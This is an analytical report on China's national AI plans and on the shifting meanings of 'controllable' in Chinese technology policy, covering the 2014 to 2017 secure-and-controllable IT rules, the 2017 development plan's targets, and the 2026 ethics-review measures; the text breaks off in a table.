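# China's national AI development goals and the meaning of controllable AI in state policy

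## How China makes AI policy, and what the word controllable covers

China's government made artificial intelligence (AI) a national goal in July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and its goal for 2030 was for China to lead the world in AI. In August 2025, the State Council added AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. AI is also part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national economic and social goals for 2026 to 2030.

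Leaders have attached a condition to these ambitions: AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The last term, *kekong* (可控), means "can be controlled", but neither the Chinese nor the English specifies who controls what. It can refer in one passage to chips that no foreign government can withhold, and a few lines later to software that a person can stop. Its meaning depends a good deal on who wrote the text and what kind of document it is.

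### Who decides

The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction of policy, and the government works out the details. The Politburo, about two dozen senior leaders under General Secretary Xi Jinping, makes the main decisions in the name of the Party's larger Central Committee. The State Council runs the ministries. The Party and the government share aims, and ministry officials are typically Party members.

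Four agencies matter most for AI. The National Development and Reform Commission handles planning, the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial and commercial uses, and the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content. The Cyberspace Administration is also a Party office, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and under that name it was one of the eight signatories of MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

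These agencies often disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes the science and industry ministries as lenient and the Cyberspace Administration as strict. A public backlash against some use of AI usually brings tighter controls, while fear of falling behind the United States loosens them. In April 2025, Qiao-Franco and van Beek expected weak economic growth to favour the two ministries.

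They also argue that neither Xi nor the Party seems to intervene in the specifics of AI policy. That may well be true of the drafting, but the Party does more than supply slogans. When the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued national rules on ethics review, the *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), the covering notice recorded the consent of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party organ. It is unknown whether the commission changed the text.

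### Which documents bind

Only some Chinese policy documents have legal force. The table ranks them from the most binding down.

| Type | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Binding on everyone |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | Binding; needs no vote in the legislature |
| Departmental measures or provisions | One or more ministries | Binding within the ministries' field; penalties rest on a law |
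| Plan | The State Council; the legislature approves five-year plans | Goals for officials; no penalty for a company that ignores them |
| Opinions | Party leadership, State Council or ministries | Direction to ministries and local governments |
| Technical standard | Standards committees | Mostly voluntary |
| Leader's speech | State media publish a summary | None in law |

Political weight runs almost the other way. A speech by Xi binds no company, yet every ministry drafts with it in mind, and a standard at the foot of the legal order can matter more to an engineer than a plan does. The research group China Media Project explains why in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025): a company must file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration before it can legally launch it in China, and to get through filing the model has to meet the agency's standards. (Filing, 备案, means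 registration with the regulator, with a security assessment where the rules require one.)

The trial measures on the ethics review of AI research and development, which MIIT and nine other departments adopted in March 2026, illustrate how the layers fit together. The full Chinese text appears in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *清风物语* (2026), an internal bulletin on discipline and integrity. Article 1 bases the measures on a law on scientific progress, a set of opinions on the ethics of science and the ministries' own 2023 review rules. Article 32 refers to four higher-level laws for punishment, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, and the measures depend on these laws for most of their penalties.

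### Why a plan is not a budget

Qiao-Franco and van Beek call the State Council's AI plans "wish lists". The 2017 plan sets broad goals but includes no budget or concrete measures for reaching them. Ministries choose the policy instruments later, often without going back to the State Council or the Politburo. Much of the support comes from provinces and cities, which offer tax breaks, grants, subsidised loans, start-up capital, cheap land and government contracts. By the end of 2021, China had 17 national AI pilot zones, where companies and research institutes could bypass some of the rules that would slow them down.

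A plan without a budget still directs money, because it shows people where support is likely to go. Mayors learn which projects their superiors will favor, and investors learn which industries can expect land, contracts and quick approvals. Xi's remarks work the same way. When he spoke to the Politburo about AI on 25 April 2025, he called for the use of intellectual property rules, taxation, government procurement and access to public facilities, but the published account gives no sum for any of them. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum of specialists on that speech, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society described such sessions as a way for Xi to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy.

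The message spread quickly. Four days after the session, Xi visited a Shanghai incubator that housed more than 100 AI companies and urged the city to take the lead, according to Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025). In May, the Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a study guide for staff and students, listed the speech as compulsory study. Even the Party committee of a provincial drug regulator, the Fujian Medical Products Administration, reprinted it in *理论学习参考* (2025).

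Local enthusiasm can put state money at risk. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin also reprints a notice from the Party's discipline commission about a former Party secretary of Zibo, a city in Shandong. Between 2019 and 2022, in a hurry for visible results, he had state firms raise money and set up a government guidance fund, which uses public money to draw in private investors. He let a private company direct the fund, and the commission found that this put huge sums of state money at risk. The notice doesn't connect the fund with AI, but guidance funds and officials of the same kind also handle AI money.

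### Anquan

The first word of the official phrase, *anquan* (安全), is as ambiguous as the last. It covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm, and it extends to national security and social order. DigiChina, a translation and analysis project at Stanford, translated the phrase as "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the same word as "safety" in 2025. When Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, the English version used "AI safety and security".

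In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed official texts on AI from China, the European Union and the United States for 2023 to 2025, linking terms that occurred within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. In the Chinese network, *anquan* had the most links, connecting to roughly 29 per cent of the other terms. They then scored its closest neighbours on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the two words always occur together). "Stability" scored highest at 0.242, followed by "evaluation" and "rights and interests"; "filing" was fifth at 0.196. In the European texts the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" (0.517), and in the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383).

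I would not lean hard on the exact order.

The Chinese scores are low and close together, and "society", which the two researchers had also expected among the closest neighbours, does not appear there. "Filing" was bound to appear because the Cyberspace Administration was writing rules for AI-generated content in the years they chose. Other evidence supports the broader finding that Chinese officials write about *anquan* in the vocabulary of public order as well as engineering. China Media Project points out that a 2025 standard for generative AI lists 31 main *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

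### Three phrases and one speech

Officials use "controllable" in three set phrases. The oldest, "secure and controllable" (安全可控), first described computer equipment that the state could trust, and officials later applied it to uses of AI. "Autonomously controllable" (自主可控) describes technology whose design and supply China itself controls. "Safe, reliable and controllable" has been the standard phrase for AI since 2017. The oldest and newest phrases are closer in Chinese than in English, because "secure" and "safe" both translate *anquan* (安全).

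Xi used two of the three on 25 April 2025 at a collective study session, a meeting the Politburo holds roughly every six weeks to hear an outside expert on one subject, after which Xi speaks. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at this one, which was only the second on AI, after one in October 2018. The fullest public account is a summary by Xinhua, the state news agency, which CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the Chinese and English side by side. Here are the two passages, in a new translation.

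| | On technology | On risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 构建自主可控、协同运行的人工智能基础软硬件系统 | 构建技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系，确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 |
| English | Build a base of AI software and hardware that is autonomously controllable and works as a whole | Set up ways to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI is safe, reliable and controllable |
| What should be controllable | Chips, basic software and the system they form | AI itself |
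| The worry | Weakness in core technologies | "Unprecedented" risks and challenges |

Both passages open with the verb 构建 ("to build"), but one is about building a supply of technology and the other a warning system. Translation can hide the difference. CSIS translates 自主可控 as "autonomous, controllable", which an English reader could easily take to mean AI that acts on its own. DigiChina's editors explain that the term means freedom from troublesome foreign dependencies or interference.

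The specialists in DigiChina's forum divided over the speech partly along this line. The writer Kevin Neville grouped "controllability" with "self-reliance" as a response to pressures such as American controls on chips. His reading fits the passage on technology but not the one on risk. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, focused on the risk passage. They noted that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks unprecedented, and that Xi named no particular risk. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018, when Xi had already asked for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable.

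This report distinguishes these meanings with three labels, which Chinese officials do not use. *Control over supply* concerns who holds the technology and who could cut it off. *Control over systems* concerns whether people can direct an AI system and stop it. *Control over effects* concerns whether the state can contain AI's effects on society, including public opinion. Achieving one kind of control does not guarantee another. For example, a laboratory could train a model entirely on Chinese chips and still be unable to stop it. A foreign chatbot could follow its users' instructions and still give answers that the Cyberspace Administration would never allow. In the April speech, the passage on technology is about supply. The passage on risk is about systems and, since Xi did not specify the risks, probably about effects too.

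### No single definition

No Chinese law or national plan appears to define controllable AI. A general AI law would be the natural place for a definition. The State Council promised a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but according to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, by April 2025 the law had become a lower priority than economic problems.

The military law scholar Li Qiang looked for a Chinese definition of "loss of control" in AI and found none when he wrote about the term for *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS. He proposed that control is lost when a system fails to run according to the goals people intended, or when people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. This definition concerns control over systems, but the entry also covers terrorists who learn from AI how to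 build nuclear or biological weapons. In that case the AI may be doing exactly what its user asked.

The ethics review measures of March 2026 come closest to an official working definition of "controllable". Under the heading "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信), Article 15 requires review committees to examine whether the system holds up in open environments, in extreme situations and under interference; whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation; and whether the developers have plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies. These criteria are far more specific than anything in the April speech, but they set no threshold for passing, and the committee that applies them usually belongs to the institution whose project is under review.

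Some projects need a second review by outside experts, and the list of these projects again extends control to a system's effects. According to China Electronics News, it includes highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk, and models able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes. Article 26 of the measures exempts a project from the expert review if it already falls under a regime, such as filing for generative AI, that includes ethics checks. The internet regulator can therefore end up doing the outside check on whether a public chatbot is controllable.

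## Secure and controllable technology before the AI plan, 2014 to 2017

Chinese officials asked for controllable computers before they asked for controllable AI. By 2013 the phrase "secure and controllable" (安全可控) had been in use for at least five years, according to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017). The guardian warriors were American companies whose products were used throughout China's networks. Graham Webster, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told a US congressional commission that security-minded Chinese officials contrasted these products with "secure and controllable" systems. The officials worried that a supplier could spy on its customers or cut them off.

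In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, disclosed PRISM, an American surveillance programme that drew on data held by US internet companies. Schaub (2015), a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, thought the disclosure had at least partly triggered China's 2014 bank rules, because it showed officials how exposed the banks were through their foreign vendors.

The other was American suspicion of Chinese equipment, which Ma Ning, a law researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, described in *Global Law Review* in 2016. In October 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives urged agencies and companies to avoid the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE. A 2013 spending law then barred four federal agencies from buying IT systems made by firms that China owned, managed or subsidised, unless the head of the agency told Congress that the purchase served the national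 interest.

On 22 May 2014 China's internet regulator announced a cybersecurity review that would examine the "security and controllability" of important IT products in systems that affect national security or the public interest. The stated aim was to stop suppliers from illegally controlling or interrupting customers' systems and from illegally collecting their data.

### Quotas for banks

The China Banking Regulatory Commission set numerical targets for banks' use of secure and controllable technology. It issued opinions with three other departments on 3 September 2014, and detailed guidelines for 2014 and 2015 followed on 26 December. According to King & Wood Mallesons' summary of both for clients, each bank had to raise the share of secure and controllable products in its IT by at least 15 per cent a year, to a minimum of 75 per cent by 2019. Five annual increases of 15 percentage points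 add up to 75, so the regulator may have assumed a starting share near zero. Each bank also had to set aside at least 5 per cent of its budget (presumably the IT budget) for research on such systems.

An appendix sorted IT products into 10 categories and more than 60 sub-categories, each with its own test. Vendors generally had to set up research and service centres in China. For certain products, Chinese citizens or institutions had to own or control the intellectual property, and the vendor had to file the source code with the regulator. Supply-chain risks also had to be controllable, which the firm's lawyers saw as a possible push towards local vendors.

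Of these requirements, only filing source code would let an inspector look for a backdoor in a product. The research centre and ownership requirements concern where a company works and who owns its technology, so a Chinese program with many security flaws could meet both.

Banks had until 15 March 2015 to submit their plans, but the detailed guidelines were still not public that month, as Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015) noted. On 16 April, Zhao Zeliang, who ran network security at the Cyberspace Administration, told foreign trade associations that the banking regulator and the industry ministry had suspended the guidelines. The United States Information Technology Office (USITO), one of those associations, reported the meeting in *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*. Zhao explained that parts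 of the guidelines did not fit China's "national principles and positions", and said the government would still require the regulator to improve security at the banks.

According to USITO, the suspension covered the December guidelines. The 75 per cent goal was in the September opinions, so it may have formally remained in place with nothing to enforce it. The regulator tried again, and SIFMA's *Comments on CBRC Draft Regulations Affecting Technology Purchases* (2015), a joint submission by more than a dozen industry groups, responded to a new draft in September 2015. It is unclear whether a final version followed.

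Even so, the rule seems to have changed what banks bought. CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* (2018) describes Chinese banks informally asking vendors whether they were "secure and controllable", and Chinese vendors using the phrase in their advertising, although nobody had officially defined it. Foreign vendors noticed an effect on their market shares. CSIS gives no figures, and the vendors had an interest in complaining, but the account is plausible because purchasing managers could still infer the government's preferences from a withdrawn rule.

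### Two laws

The legislature adopted this vocabulary in the National Security Law, passed on 1 July 2015. In DigiChina's translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), Article 25 commits the state to "security and controllability" in three places: the main technologies behind computer networks, the infrastructure the country depends on most, and the systems and data that important fields use. Article 24 calls for "indigenous, controllable" strategic technologies. "Indigenous" translates 自主, the first half of 自主可控 ("autonomously controllable"). Article 59 provides for national security reviews of foreign investment, key technologies and IT products. Bodeen (2015) reported on the day the law passed that it contained no details on how China would reach these goals.

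Article 25 also commits the state to stopping the spread of "unlawful or harmful information". The article therefore covers control over both the supply of technology and its effects, but it uses "controllable" only for the first.

The Cybersecurity Law, passed in November 2016 and in effect from June 2017, uses "trustworthy" instead of "controllable". Article 16 directs governments to promote "secure and trustworthy" network products and services, as translated in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018). (This paragraph describes the original law; CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the text as amended in October 2025.) The related duties are fairly concrete. Article 22 forbids suppliers to install malicious programs or to end security maintenance before the agreed date. Article 35 requires a national security review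 when operators of critical infrastructure, such as power, transport and finance, buy products that might affect national security.

Four days after the vote, Zhao Zeliang treated "secure and reliable", "secure and trustworthy" and "indigenous and controllable" as equivalent, according to USITO's *CAC Speaks About PRC Cybersecurity Law*. This gave foreign companies little reason to see "trustworthy" as a concession. He said all three terms applied only to products for critical infrastructure that could affect national security, and that none was meant as a trade barrier.

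The older wording returned within three months, when the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules in February 2017 for the security review, which was meant to ensure that products were "secure and controllable". Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Review Takes Shape in China* lists the four risks that reviewers would weigh: someone unlawfully controlling or interrupting a product; problems in its development, delivery or technical support; a supplier using it to collect data illegally; and a supplier exploiting its customers' dependence. This list was much closer to a definition than anything in either law.

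### A score for controllability

Officials needed a scale for comparing one processor or operating system with another. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted one in 2016. The government issued it as GB/T 36630 in September 2018, and it took effect in April 2019. GB/T marks a recommended standard. One part contains general principles, and the other four cover processors, operating systems, office software and general-purpose computers.

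The general part, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), defines the goal as three rights of the user.

| The user's right | What the supplier must not do | What evaluators look at |
|---|---|---|
| Control of data | Obtain the user's data without authorisation | How the supplier collects, stores, uses and destroys data |
| Control of the product | Manipulate the product over the network without authorisation | Whether the product's functions match the supplier's claims |
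| Choice of product | Exploit dependence by withdrawing support, forcing updates or cutting off supply | Continuity of supply, core components, traceability of the supply chain |

The second right sounds like the test of user control in the 2026 ethics measures, but it addresses a different threat. In 2018 the standard-setters feared that a company would gain access to its customers' machines, and they were not considering machines that act on their own.

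Some failures end an evaluation at once. A processor, for example, scores zero if a court has found that it infringes someone's intellectual property and the maker has not settled the matter. Otherwise evaluators score a list of indicators. For operating systems, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.3-2018* (2018) lists eight, including the transparency of the design and the supplier's ability to reproduce the product, capacity for research on key technologies, and handling of data. The evaluation leaves out the product's functions and security performance, which other standards cover. A high score therefore means that the supplier has little power over the customer, but it is not evidence that the software resists attack.

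Source code was the hardest point in the drafting. The 2016 drafts required suppliers to disclose it, and CIO Dive reported the argument that nothing else could prove a product had no back doors. Microsoft replied that sharing code "only proves there is source code" (quoted in Fortune, 2016). Intel, IBM and several Chinese companies also objected. Microsoft had a point, since an inspector can miss a flaw when reading a program, and reading it does not show that the customer's copy came from the same code. Ma, who supported security reviews, conceded that they rarely catch undisclosed vulnerabilities.

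According to industry sources cited by CSIS, TC260 removed the source code requirement from the final texts. Other requirements came close to demanding source code. Suppliers had to be able to "completely reproduce the full process of product design", and evaluators judged whether the core team and the product were free from the influence of "economic and political factors". There was no official pass mark, but each customer could set a minimum score and reject suppliers that fell below it.

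### The dispute over foreign suppliers

Foreign business groups thought these measures amounted to protection for Chinese firms. The US-China Business Council's *Technology Security and IT in China* (2016) described "secure and controllable" as an ambiguous label for domestic products. European industry associations thought the banking quota would shut out almost all foreign suppliers, according to Bitkom's *Joint EU Industry Letter China Banking Regulation*. The European Chamber's *Submission of Comments to TC260 on Secure & Controllable Standards* (2016) asked TC260 to remove the draft standards' requirements on source code and on keeping data in China. It also asked whether a "recommended" standard would become compulsory in practice for state-owned enterprises.

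The strongest evidence on their side is the list of drafters. Puhua Basic Software, a Chinese maker of operating systems, helped write the operating-system part, whose criteria its foreign competitors would have to meet. TC260 had let foreign companies join some of its working groups in 2016. But CSIS describes a case in which a group with foreign members voted down an encryption proposal, and the committee moved the proposal to a group that foreigners could not join.

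The United States pressed China on its "secure and controllable" policies at the highest level. At the 2015 summit between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, and at two meetings in 2016, China committed to restraint in applying them to the commercial sector, according to the US trade report reproduced by the USC US-China Institute. American trade officials still listed the policies among their concerns in 2026, as China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) reports.

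Zhao replied in September 2016 that the review applied equally to everyone and targeted no country. In the same remarks, reported in USITO's *Zhao Zeliang's Thoughts on Cybersecurity Review Regime*, he cited Snowden as proof that countries with a technological lead can use IT products to manipulate other people's systems. Not everyone in China saw the review this way. The computer scientist Ni Guangnan, whom Ma quotes, had regretted that China had no review in 2012, because it might have used one against American firms to restrain the measures against Huawei and ZTE. Ma thought this was a mistake because a review built for retaliation would do little for security, would ignore the faults of Chinese suppliers and could deprive the country of good technology. Huawei's chief executive, Eric Xu, made a similar case for an open market in the South China Morning Post's *China's cybersecurity rules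 could backfire*.

Much of the dispute comes from treating the fear of surveillance and the fear of being cut off from supply as one problem. A foreign supplier can ease the fear of surveillance by opening its code to inspectors, storing data in China and accepting outside tests. It can do almost nothing about the fear of being cut off, because its own government can order it to stop selling, whatever the company has promised. A criterion about "political factors" will therefore count against American firms even if the evaluator is fair. This makes the standards discriminatory in effect, as the critics said, but the worry behind them was more than a pretext. After 2022, American restrictions made being cut off the central concern in Chinese policy on chips.

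### An AI plan without the phrase

In May 2016, while TC260 was working on its scoring system, the government published a three-year plan for AI, which CSET translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. "Internet+" was the State Council's campaign to bring the internet into traditional industries, and AI entered national planning as part of that campaign.

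The plan called for China to have basic platforms for AI research, a working system of standards, and several world-leading AI companies by 2018. China was also to catch up with the rest of the world overall by then and lead in some applications. The market for AI applications was to be on the order of 100 billion yuan, or about $14.5 billion at the exchange rate CSET gives.

The plan set out nine groups of projects to reach this goal. Two covered core technology and shared resources such as training data and computing clusters. The other seven covered products: smart homes, vehicles, drones and other unmanned systems, security equipment, smart terminals, wearable devices and robots. The plan listed existing central funds, venture capital and corporate bonds as sources of funding but gave no amount.

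The plan does not require AI to be controllable. It calls for a "green and safe" industry and for standards on cybersecurity and privacy, but it mostly uses "control" to describe what machines do, as in "intelligent decision control" or the remote control of drones. It treats security largely as a market. For example, one project promotes image recognition and biometrics for residential communities and public places. The plan lists chips and operating systems, which TC260 was learning to score, among the technologies to support. Yet it presents them as foundations for new products and encourages companies to combine domestic and foreign resources for innovation.

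In 2014, security and controllability was a criterion for bank equipment. The State Council's plan of July 2017 added the condition that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable", and companies soon adopted the language. CSIS noted that in May 2018 Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, called "security and controllability" the highest principle of AI research and development.

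## The 2017 plan and its targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The "Internet+" plan of May 2016 set goals for only the next two years. The State Council then issued a separate plan for AI, dated 8 July 2017 and released on 20 July, with goals up to 2030. This plan devotes far less space to keeping AI controllable than to what AI should do for the economy, public services and national defence.

### Why the plan appeared in 2017

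The role of Chinese engineers is the best documented. The day after the release, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, told reporters that Xu Kuangdi and other academicians (members of China's national academies) had proposed a major AI research programme in July 2016. He said the leadership "quickly adopted" the idea and decided to draw up a plan (State Council Information Office, 2017). The science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering wrote the draft under Vice-Premier Liu Yandong. Several hundred experts took part, some from companies. The Politburo's Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, approved the plan.

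A vice-minister has reasons to present policy as a prompt response to expert advice, but the plan's wording also shows the engineers' influence. Pan Yunhe, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016) that the internet, sensors and big data had brought AI to a new stage. He recommended five lines of research: big data; crowds connected through the internet; combining text, images and sound; pairing humans with machines; and autonomous systems. The State Council's goals for 2020 list the same five. Pan thanked Xu and Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2025, for their help.

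The popular explanation for the plan is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who had advised on the plan called this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Quartz also reported that two professors had linked the Go defeats to the plan, but both accounts come from a single New York Times article, which did not name the professors. Ding adds that Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" hit their 2016 peak just after the match, and that Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on the match in April. The searches are evidence of public excitement but don't establish what moved the leadership. Still, the academicians made their proposal only four months after the match, and Pan's article discusses AlphaGo,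 so the match probably helped their case.

The Asia Society notes that the plan came out less than two months after Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, resigned his last game against AlphaGo in May 2017. His defeat did not start the plan, which had already been in drafting for months, but it may have added to the excitement around the release.

American influence is harder to judge. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, and some analysts saw similarities between them and the Chinese plan. Ding considers it a reasonable hypothesis that American strategy partly inspired the plan, but he also warns of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that other governments reason as one's own does. Xu's group made its proposal three months before the first American report, so the reports could have shaped the text but not the original idea. Li confirmed that the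 drafters had studied foreign plans and the strategies of large foreign companies. He did not name any country's plan, and he stressed how hard those companies worked to recruit talent.

Bureaucratic interest also shaped the plan. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) argued in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* that the Ministry of Science and Technology was the driving force, and that AI offered this "waning" ministry a way to stay relevant. The 2016 plan had tasked four agencies with advancing the AI industry. The 2017 plan put its implementation office inside the science ministry and did not name the other three agencies. According to Ding, 15 offices were involved by the time the implementation office opened.

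The plan's opening pages also cite slower economic growth, an ageing population and international competition. These problems were all several years old by 2017, so they explain the plan's contents better than its timing.

### Three steps to 2030

The 2017 plan ranked China second in the world in scientific papers and patents on AI, and first in speech and image recognition. It also acknowledged large gaps in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips, software and top talent. It called for China to close these gaps by 2020 and take the lead by 2030. The table combines DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) with the original Chinese text.

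| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's position | In step with the most advanced countries | World-leading in some technologies and applications | World-leading overall |
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Theory | Important progress in the five lines of research | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; advances in AI that can learn autonomously | Major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence |
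| Law and ethics | First ethical norms and rules in some areas | A first system of laws, ethical norms and policies | A more complete system |
| Security assessment | No goal | Capacity to assess AI security and keep it under control | No separate goal |

The plan's best-known goal is less clear in Chinese than in English. In DigiChina's translation, China is to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. But Chinese has no articles, and the adjective 主要 can mean "main" or "major". The State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), the government's own English summary, translates the goal as becoming "a global innovation center". The government may have toned down the English for foreign readers, but it is also a fair translation. Under either reading, the plan aims for a world-leading level overall in AI theory, technology and applications.

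The money figures measure output. Ding translates the Chinese word for "scale" as gross output, meaning all sales, including sales to other industries. The government's English summary also uses the term "total output value", and converts 1 trillion yuan to about $148 billion. Gross output counts some goods twice. A chip used in a robot, for example, counts when the chipmaker sells it and again as part of the robot's price.

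The plan required the fastest growth before 2020. Ding cites an estimate from the research company iiMedia that China's AI industry produced 10 billion yuan in 2016 and would reach about 15 billion in 2017. The 2020 target of 150 billion yuan therefore required a tenfold increase in three years, or more than doubling every year. After that, the core industry had to grow by only about 22 per cent a year to meet the 2025 target and 20 per cent a year to meet the 2030 one. Ding cautions that the State Council may have started from a different estimate. That seems likely, because officials rarely choose a target that requires such fast growth when they will have to report on it.

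The plan does not define what counts as "core". Ding finds the most credible distinction in the 2016 plan, which listed core AI technologies, such as deep learning and computer vision, separately from its groups of products. On that reading, a robot maker belongs to the related industries. But the 2017 plan lists smart robots and self-driving vehicles among the "new AI industries", and Li described them as fields that AI had created, distinct from the older industries that it would upgrade. On his reading, robots could well count as core. Reclassifying them could move billions of yuan from one column of the table to the other without any change in production, which matters for any claim that China met the targets.

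### Principles and tasks

The plan has four principles. "Technology-led" puts long-term research ahead of quick returns. "Systems layout" means the state coordinates projects, research bases and talent, and uses the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on large undertakings. "Market-dominant" lets companies choose technical routes and lead on product standards, while the government plans, regulates and guards against risks. "Open-source and open" covers shared software, international research and technology exchange between civilian and military users.

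State coordination and market choice conflict. Li said officials meant to combine them by having the government handle core, major and forward-looking work and leave the rest to companies. Triolo and Graham Webster, two of the plan's translators, doubted that government scientists and planners would lead in practice, because private companies held the data and could pay for the best people. They expected Chinese companies to be among the world leaders in several AI applications by 2030, possibly without much help from a plan.

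Most of the plan describes six groups of tasks. The longest group covers research and lists eight fields of basic theory, eight key technologies and five kinds of shared platform, one of which would test the security of AI algorithms. Universities were to train researchers by opening AI institutes and making AI a separate discipline, and recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents programme were to attract scientists from abroad.

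The plan's economic tasks apply AI to manufacturing, farming, logistics, finance, commerce and the home. A third group of tasks covers public services and government, with aims ranging from software that helps judges review evidence to companionship assistants for old people. This group also covers policing, and calls for biometric identification, video analysis and a system for the "monitoring, early warning and control" of threats to public safety. Elsewhere the plan states that AI could detect changes in how groups of people think and feel, and would be irreplaceable in maintaining social stability. These passages concern the state's use of AI to control society, rather than keeping AI itself controllable.

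A fourth group concerns military-civil integration, the policy of sharing technology and resources between the armed forces and the civilian economy. The plan called for regular communication between universities, research institutes, companies and the arms industry, and for common technical standards. Civilian researchers were to join defence projects, and the results of military research were to be put to civilian use. AI was to support command decisions, war games ("military deduction" in the translation), and weapons and equipment.

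Foreign readers paid much attention to the plan's military passages. Rogier Creemers, another of the translators, thought they overstated the passages' importance, since the military was one goal among many and the Chinese leadership was mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of health care. His colleague Elsa Kania took the military aims more seriously but expected difficulty moving breakthroughs between the civilian and military sectors. The military passages do not separately require human control or specify which decisions must stay with an officer. The only safeguard that applies to them is the general condition that AI develop controllably.

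A fifth group covers infrastructure, including 5G networks, databases and supercomputers. The last sets up the research programme that the academicians had proposed.

### One megaproject and many programmes

The 2017 plan called its research programme "1+N". The "1" was a new megaproject, a large state research programme with its own funding, for basic theory and technologies that many industries could share. The "N" was the existing programmes that already funded related work.

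| Part | Programme | Contribution to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New-generation AI megaproject | Basic theory and shared technologies |
| N | Earlier megaprojects for core electronics, chips, basic software and chipmaking equipment | AI hardware and software |
| N | Other "Sci-Tech Innovation 2030" projects | Brain science, quantum computing, robotics, big data |
| N | National Key R&D Programme | High-performance computing and applied research |
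| N | National Natural Science Foundation | Research across disciplines, on topics scientists choose |

AI became the sixteenth project in the "Sci-Tech Innovation 2030" group. According to Ding, the government added it in February 2017, five months before it published the plan, which is further evidence that the main decisions came before Ke Jie's match. The project later funded research through competitive calls, including one for 560 million yuan in the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2020 guide for applicants, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*.

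Under 1+N, existing programmes could support AI quickly, without waiting for a new budget. But when a chip research grant supports both an older programme and the AI plan, officials can report it under either, which makes total AI funding hard to count. Ding notes that sceptics had dismissed earlier megaprojects as old programmes under a new name. US-based scientists who worked with the Chinese Academy of Sciences had also complained that megaprojects took money from research that scientists proposed themselves.

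The plan's description of the new megaproject does not mention chips, and the clearest commitment on AI hardware falls to the older programmes. Control over supply, one sense of "controllable", was therefore a small part of the AI plan, even though the drafters knew that China lagged in high-end chips. The plan encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign firms and open laboratories abroad, and invited foreign companies to do research in China. Li also welcomed leading foreign AI companies. In the summer of 2017 the government still expected to narrow the gap partly by trading with the countries that were ahead.

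### The passages on control

Forms of the word "controllable" (可控) occur three times in the Chinese text. These translations are more literal than DigiChina's.

| Chinese | Literal translation | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展 | Ensure that AI develops safely, reliably and controllably | The end of a paragraph on AI's risks |
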